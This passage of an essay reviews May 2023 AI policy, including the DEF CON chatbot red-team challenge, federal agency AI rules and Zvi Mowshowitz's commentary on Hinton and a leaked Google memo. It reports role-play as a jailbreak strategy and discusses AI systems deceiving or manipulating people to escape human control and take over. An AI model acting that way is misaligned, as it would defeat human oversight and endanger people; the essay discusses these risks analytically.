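Accounts differ on whether role-play worked. ITPro Today reported that the chatbots mostly resisted requests to act as an evil twin or a kindly grandmother, but the organisers' own summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role-play among the successful strategies. Perhaps the companies had trained their models to resist well-known role-play prompts but not new ones.

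The exercise was less useful for judging which company's model was safest. The organisers did not label the data by company, and the eight systems were not comparable, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied products with extra filters around the model. Two of the five people who wrote up the findings worked for Google and Cohere, though the organisers said the analysis was independent.

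The challenges also reflected the White House's concerns. The organisers based them on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding set of five principles that the White House published in 2022, and their slides matched each challenge to one or more of the principles. The challenges covered every principle except the one that people should be able to opt out of an automated system and reach a human, which nobody can really test by typing at a chatbot. No challenge tested whether a model would pursue goals of its own or resist correction.

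Heather Frase of Georgetown University had warned on the day of the announcement that a one-time event might be less thorough than a long audit. Fist would have preferred tests before release, since all of these models were already in use. Alan Mislove, an official in the White House science office, was more positive, saying in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that the event had proved outside red-teaming could work for AI on a large scale. It did show that thousands of people would queue to take part, and it gave researchers a large set of conversations to study. But *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) argues that officials and companies who treat red-teaming as an answer to every risk come close to "security theater". The DEF CON results support some of that caution, because a participant with 50 minutes can find a flaw but can't show that a model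 has none.

### Rules for the government's own use of AI

The third measure was a promise that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, would publish draft rules for their use of AI that summer. OMB missed that deadline and released the draft on 1 November 2023. Its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) records that the public then had until 5 December to comment.

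Harris announced the final policy on 28 March 2024. Agencies had until 1 December to put safeguards on any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. For example, Axios' *White House releases AI guidance for agencies* (2024) noted that travellers would be able to refuse facial recognition at airport security. Agencies also had to publish a list of their AI uses every year, and to tell the public when they exempted a system from the rules and why, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

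The Trump administration replaced the policy in April 2025 but kept most of it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found that agencies still had to test high-impact systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them and let humans intervene. Agencies also still had to appoint a chief AI officer, which at least 57 had done by July 2024. The new memo gave them until April 2026 to comply. Its list of high-impact uses no longer included election infrastructure or copying a person's likeness without consent.

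This measure probably had the most practical effect of the three, and it was the only one that imposed requirements. Those requirements applied to federal agencies, so they could affect AI companies only through their sales to the government.

### Critics and later meetings

Some AI experts criticised the administration for leaving others out of the meeting, according to an Ars Technica report reposted in TNN Support's *President Biden meets with AI CEOs at the White House*. Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told *The Guardian* that the announcements were a "useful step" but that the companies needed saving from themselves, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks* (2023). Their leaders knew the risks, he said, but each felt unable to slow down while the others raced ahead. If he was right, appeals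 to their sense of responsibility could not achieve much. A reporter on the press call had asked whether the administration trusted the companies, given the history of social media, and the official replied that the administration wanted to discuss how they would keep their pledges.

The administration also held a listening session on 23 May, where workers from call centres, trucking, warehouses, health care and gig work discussed employers' use of software to monitor them. In June Biden met critics of the big technology companies in San Francisco. In July Harris met ten leaders of labour, consumer and civil rights groups, including Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

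The July guests described older people targeted by scammers using AI, women denied job interviews by a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks and risked injury because automated trackers were timing them. Harris rejected what she called the "false choice" between innovation and protecting the public, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Consumer Protection, Labor*.

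So the administration did listen to people outside the companies, though it listened to the companies first. Four government officials were listed for the July meeting, compared with ten in May, and neither the commerce secretary nor the national security adviser was included. Nobody at the July meeting came from an organisation mainly concerned with existential risk. Critics such as Gebru and Whittaker, who thought present harms were getting too little attention, had a stronger case against the newspapers that spring than against Harris.

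### From voluntary commitments to a revoked order

After the May meeting, White House staff worked to get firmer promises from the companies. Fortune (2023) reported that by 20 June senior officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week. On 21 July Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: the four from the May meeting, plus Amazon, Inflection and Meta.

The commitments covered all three subjects discussed in May. The companies promised to have outside experts test their systems before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks. The commitments were much more specific than anything the White House had reported in May, but they had no legal force, and each company could largely decide for itself how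 much testing was enough.

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that made part of this a legal duty. It required companies building the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red-teaming tests. The order also covered privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers, and the OMB policy was one of its main results.

The order addressed loss of control, which the May documents had not mentioned, by including models that could evade human control through deception in its definition of those of most concern. Two days later Harris was in London to give a speech and attend a global summit on AI safety. She acknowledged that AI might endanger humanity's existence, but asked whether losing health coverage because of a faulty algorithm is not existential for an older man. Whittaker had made almost the same argument against Hinton in the spring.

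Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do so alone because Congress had never passed a law requiring the reports, although the official on the May 2023 press call had said that Congress needed to act. The revocation did not automatically cancel agencies' earlier actions under the order, and three days later Trump ordered a review of them.

In early June 2026, however, Trump signed an order of his own under which the government, if the companies agree, tests the most advanced models and gets early access to those with strong hacking abilities. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would instead require regular outside audits and block state laws on AI model development for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far but expected that opposition from House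 Democrats and doubts among Republican leaders would stop it.

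## What Zvi Mowshowitz made of the week

Mowshowitz named both Code Interpreter, a programming tool, and Geoffrey Hinton in the title of *AI #10*. The pairing suits him, since he was a paying OpenAI customer who also thought that much more capable AI would probably end in ruin. The subjects were also connected, because Hinton had told Metz that he worried about companies letting AI systems write and run their own code, and Code Interpreter did this on a small scale.

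### Code Interpreter

Code Interpreter let a user ask a question about a spreadsheet in plain English. The model wrote a program to find the answer, OpenAI's servers ran it in an isolated environment, and the model read the output. If the program crashed, the model could read the error message and try again. Running code helped because language models often get long sums wrong, while a short program can add up a column of figures exactly.

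The software developer Simon Willison (2023) used it that spring to write and run speed tests on Python code that worked with SQLite, a common database. Mowshowitz did not get access until the week of *AI #12*, and even then lacked the plug-ins that OpenAI was giving other users.

OpenAI opened Code Interpreter to all paying GPT-4 users in July. A commenter on *AI #20* then tried it on a LessWrong data puzzle that listed the members of a green team and a blue team in each game and which side had won. The task was to find which teams beat a particular opponent. Code Interpreter collected every game that opponent had played, then looked only at the games blue had won. The opponent was sometimes green and sometimes blue, so some of those were its own victories. The code ran without an error message that would have warned the model or the user.

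Such tools are now common. Willison's collection of posts on the subject, *code-interpreter* (2026), describes one in Meta's chatbot, and ChatGPT and Claude also have them.

### Hinton and the people he did not persuade

In *AI #11*, published on 11 May, Mowshowitz gave Hinton his own heading and clearly enjoyed his replies to critics. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, had written on Twitter that most AI researchers thought the idea of AI ending civilisation was "baloney". Hinton answered that most people once thought the earth was flat, and asked how Domingos planned to stop a much smarter system from manipulating people into giving it control. Domingos replied that his readers were already manipulated every day by people less clever than they were, and seemed fine with it.

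Mowshowitz thought this should make people worry more, because it shows how easy manipulation is. He was right that it doesn't answer Hinton's question. Still, people may have coped so far because advertisers and politicians compete and often pull in opposite directions. Thousands of copies of one AI system with the same goal would not cancel each other out.

He was harsher about the economist Tyler Cowen, who had said that Hinton's concerns had not changed his view much. Mowshowitz summarized Cowen as assuming that the future will look like the past, and that economists are therefore "the real AI experts". In a footnote, he admitted that his attempts at a proper reply kept turning into rants, and offered to work through the disagreement with Cowen.

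The sarcasm doesn't address the stronger part of Cowen's position, that someone can understand neural networks very well and still misjudge what people will do with them, as Hinton had with radiologists. In the LessWrong comments on *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, a reader quoted An Tang, a Montreal radiologist, who expected a doctor and an algorithm together to do better than either alone because they make different mistakes. Hinton had overlooked that possibility in 2016. But the pairing only helps while the doctor catches errors that the machine misses, and in 2023 Hinton feared machines that would be better than people at nearly everything.

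Cowen's colleague Alex Tabarrok joked that dogs had mostly solved the problem of getting humans to serve their interests, but that he didn't want to be a dog. Dogs look like a counterexample to Hinton's claim that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky replied that dogs did not design people, and that people breed and neuter dogs to make them more convenient. He argued that people keep dogs because they cannot build anything that does the job better, whereas a superintelligence could replace humans with something that suited it better.

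Mowshowitz agreed. I see a different weak point than Tabarrok did. Many owners would refuse to trade their dog for a better one because they care about that particular animal. An AI that cared about people in the same way would not replace them, but nobody in 2023 knew how to build one reliably.

Megan McArdle, a *Washington Post* columnist, thought a race to build such systems was inevitable and that there was no way to pause it, so she preferred to hope for the best. Mowshowitz objected that she had chosen optimism because it felt better, without asking whether the facts supported it. He had more sympathy for people who wanted faster AI because they despaired of progress anywhere else. Altman, for example, had written that technology-driven growth was the only fix he could think of for the US national debt. Mowshowitz guessed that such despair drove most enthusiasm for faster AI, and that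 many enthusiasts would change their minds if governments let people build more housing and other useful things. He had no survey to support this, and it doesn't explain companies that want faster AI because they expect to make money.

Mowshowitz acknowledged that some steps in his own case were weaker than others when he discussed an argument by Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's. Bensinger argued that, by default, AI systems able to reason across all the hard sciences would not value human survival, would want to kill everyone if they could, and would soon be capable enough to do it. He also thought it very unlikely that anyone would find a technical solution or agree to wait before such systems arrived. Mowshowitz said that he, like most others, was most doubtful of the claim about capability, and that Bensinger had done too little to justify it. He still expected ruin, because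 he saw many other obstacles even if early systems turned out weaker.

Mowshowitz and Hinton disagreed on policy more than Mowshowitz's admiring tone suggests. Hinton had just told *Wired* that he had never said AI development should stop, and that he wanted as much effort to go into preventing bad consequences as into development. Mowshowitz quoted this without objecting, but elsewhere in the same issue he wrote that people must prevent systems powerful enough to take over from being built until humanity is willing and able to keep permanent control of them.

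### When to worry about robots

Some readers were calm about AI because robots are clumsy, and they thought an AI that cannot handle physical objects could not run a world without people. In *AI #10*, Mowshowitz asked them what would change their minds. A reader who had worked for a robotics company answered with a scale of fire alarms, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #11*. The lowest was a car that drives itself more safely than a person through a construction zone on a rainy night, mainly using cameras. The next was a robot that can do plumbing and rewire old houses, followed by factories without workers that reorganise themselves for each new product. The highest was chains of such factories that use robotic trucks to supply one another.

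Mowshowitz complained that these all described robotics as already solved, so people would start to worry about AI solving robotics only after it had done so. The reader replied in the comments that he had meant the alarms fire departments use to decide how many engines to send, and that he thought GPT-4 had already set off the smoke alarm.

He also explained why he expected the plumbing robot to take a while. Robots had long been able to do particular tasks correctly 90% to 99.9% of the time, but each further step in reliability takes about as much work as the one before, and most real jobs need several more steps. That answers Mowshowitz's complaint fairly well. A scale can be useful for judging how large a response is needed, even if it's little help in deciding when to begin preparing.

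### The verdict on the White House

Mowshowitz published *AI #10* too early to judge the White House meeting. In *AI #11*, he was mostly disappointed by it. He called Biden's remark about enormous potential and danger "great stuff", but complained that the president had left the room. Leaving early is weak evidence of how seriously a president takes something. The fact that none of the day's documents mentioned extinction would have supported his point better.

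Mowshowitz thought the $140 million for research institutes was unlikely to matter much either way, because it was a small sum aimed at everyday uses and ethics. He liked the public testing of chatbots because it established that somebody outside the companies should evaluate models. But he called the principles they would be tested against "nonsense" and did not expect the results to matter yet. He wrote that the draft rules for federal agencies were "presumably not worth anything".

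That last judgement was too quick. The rules later bound agencies under two presidents, and they protect people from some faulty decisions by government software. They don't address the danger Mowshowitz cared about most, an AI system that escapes human control, so his low opinion of them makes more sense as a judgement about extinction risk than about how government uses software.

Other people on Twitter thought the White House had gone too far. One of them, Anton, suspected that the companies were using public fear to get rules that would protect them from competitors. Mowshowitz joked that he would be relieved if anyone involved knew exactly what they were doing, even with bad intentions, but the suspicion deserved a better answer. Altman had told the interviewer Patrick Collison that sufficiently large models should have to go through safety checks, and OpenAI would clearly influence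 how such checks worked. On the other hand, a rule based on size would apply to OpenAI first, and to small rivals only once they grew.

Mowshowitz also endorsed Bensinger's claim that any policy clearly feasible at the time would probably not be enough on its own to prevent human extinction. He wanted governments to take the feasible steps while campaigners said openly that much more was needed. There was good reason to say so early, because the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article had made politicians discuss ideas that many people in the field had dismissed as unrealistic. But telling officials that none of the available options would prevent extinction does little to help them choose between those options.

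Hinton gave China as his main reason for not signing the pause letter. On that subject, Mowshowitz quoted the podcaster Robert Wiblin, who argued that China was falling further behind because it lacked advanced chips. Wiblin added that if China did deploy a dangerous model first, it would very likely be one that was trained in the United States and whose weights hackers had stolen. Mowshowitz compared this to the many superhero films in which the hero builds a dangerous device to keep it safe and the villain steals it. Nobody needs to steal weights that a company has published, which is why a leaked Google memo alarmed Mowshowitz.

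### The leaked Google memo

SemiAnalysis, a publication about the chip industry, released the memo on 4 May, and Willison called it "something of a bombshell". In it, a Google employee wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. Meta had shared the weights of its Llama model with researchers in February, and somebody soon leaked them to the public. Within weeks, outsiders had found cheap ways to adapt Llama and run it on ordinary computers. The employee asked why anyone would pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was nearly as good, and wanted Google to become a leader in open-source AI.

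In *AI #11*, Mowshowitz wrote that if the memo was right, "we live in a highly doomed world". He thought the remaining means of controlling AI depended on dangerous systems needing very large training runs and on only a few laboratories being in the lead. Three laboratories, or even five across two countries, might agree to be careful, but a hundred thousand developers could not, and the least careful would move fastest. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and somebody would eventually remove the safeguards on purpose. So he thought open release could kill everyone even if making AI safe turned out to be fairly easy.

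This argument depends on how dangerous the released model is. The open models of May 2023 could not have killed everyone, and people learned a lot from studying them. Mowshowitz was worried about where releasing models openly would lead. A company that has built its business on free models may find it hard to stop releasing them when they become dangerous.

Mowshowitz was relieved to find the memo unconvincing. Outsiders had made good copies of existing chatbots and found clever ways to cut costs, but they relied on Meta to pay for the original training, and Google could use their methods too. He also thought people would happily pay for a slightly better model. He was paying OpenAI $20 a month and would consider cancelling only once a free model reached what he called "GPT-3.95". He thought image generators showed the same thing. He used the free Stable Diffusion on his own computer, but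 thought anyone serious about quality would choose Midjourney, which charged, unless they needed privacy, unusual customisation or forbidden content.

A leaderboard in the same issue roughly supports Mowshowitz's claim that the best model was well ahead. It ranked chatbots using Elo ratings, the system used in chess, based on which of two chatbots' answers people preferred. GPT-4 had 1274 points, GPT-3.5 had 1155, and Vicuna, a free model built on Llama, had 1083. Ignoring ties, these ratings imply that people would choose GPT-4 over Vicuna about 75% of the time. But they would choose Vicuna about 40% of the time over GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, which is impressive for a model so cheap to make.

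Mowshowitz was less certain than his flat "No" to the memo suggests. In another item he repeated a report that Dromedary, also built on Llama, might match GPT-4 on some tests, and reacted with "Yikes".

By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were some months behind the strongest closed ones. Most of the leading open models came from Chinese companies. Neither Wiblin nor the memo's author, who expected Meta to benefit most, had foreseen this. Mowshowitz was right that people would keep paying for the best models. The gap is less reassuring for safety, because it leaves only a few months to prepare for a dangerous ability before anyone can download a model that has it. In *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he was still weighing the danger of many people having very powerful AI against the danger of only a few having it.
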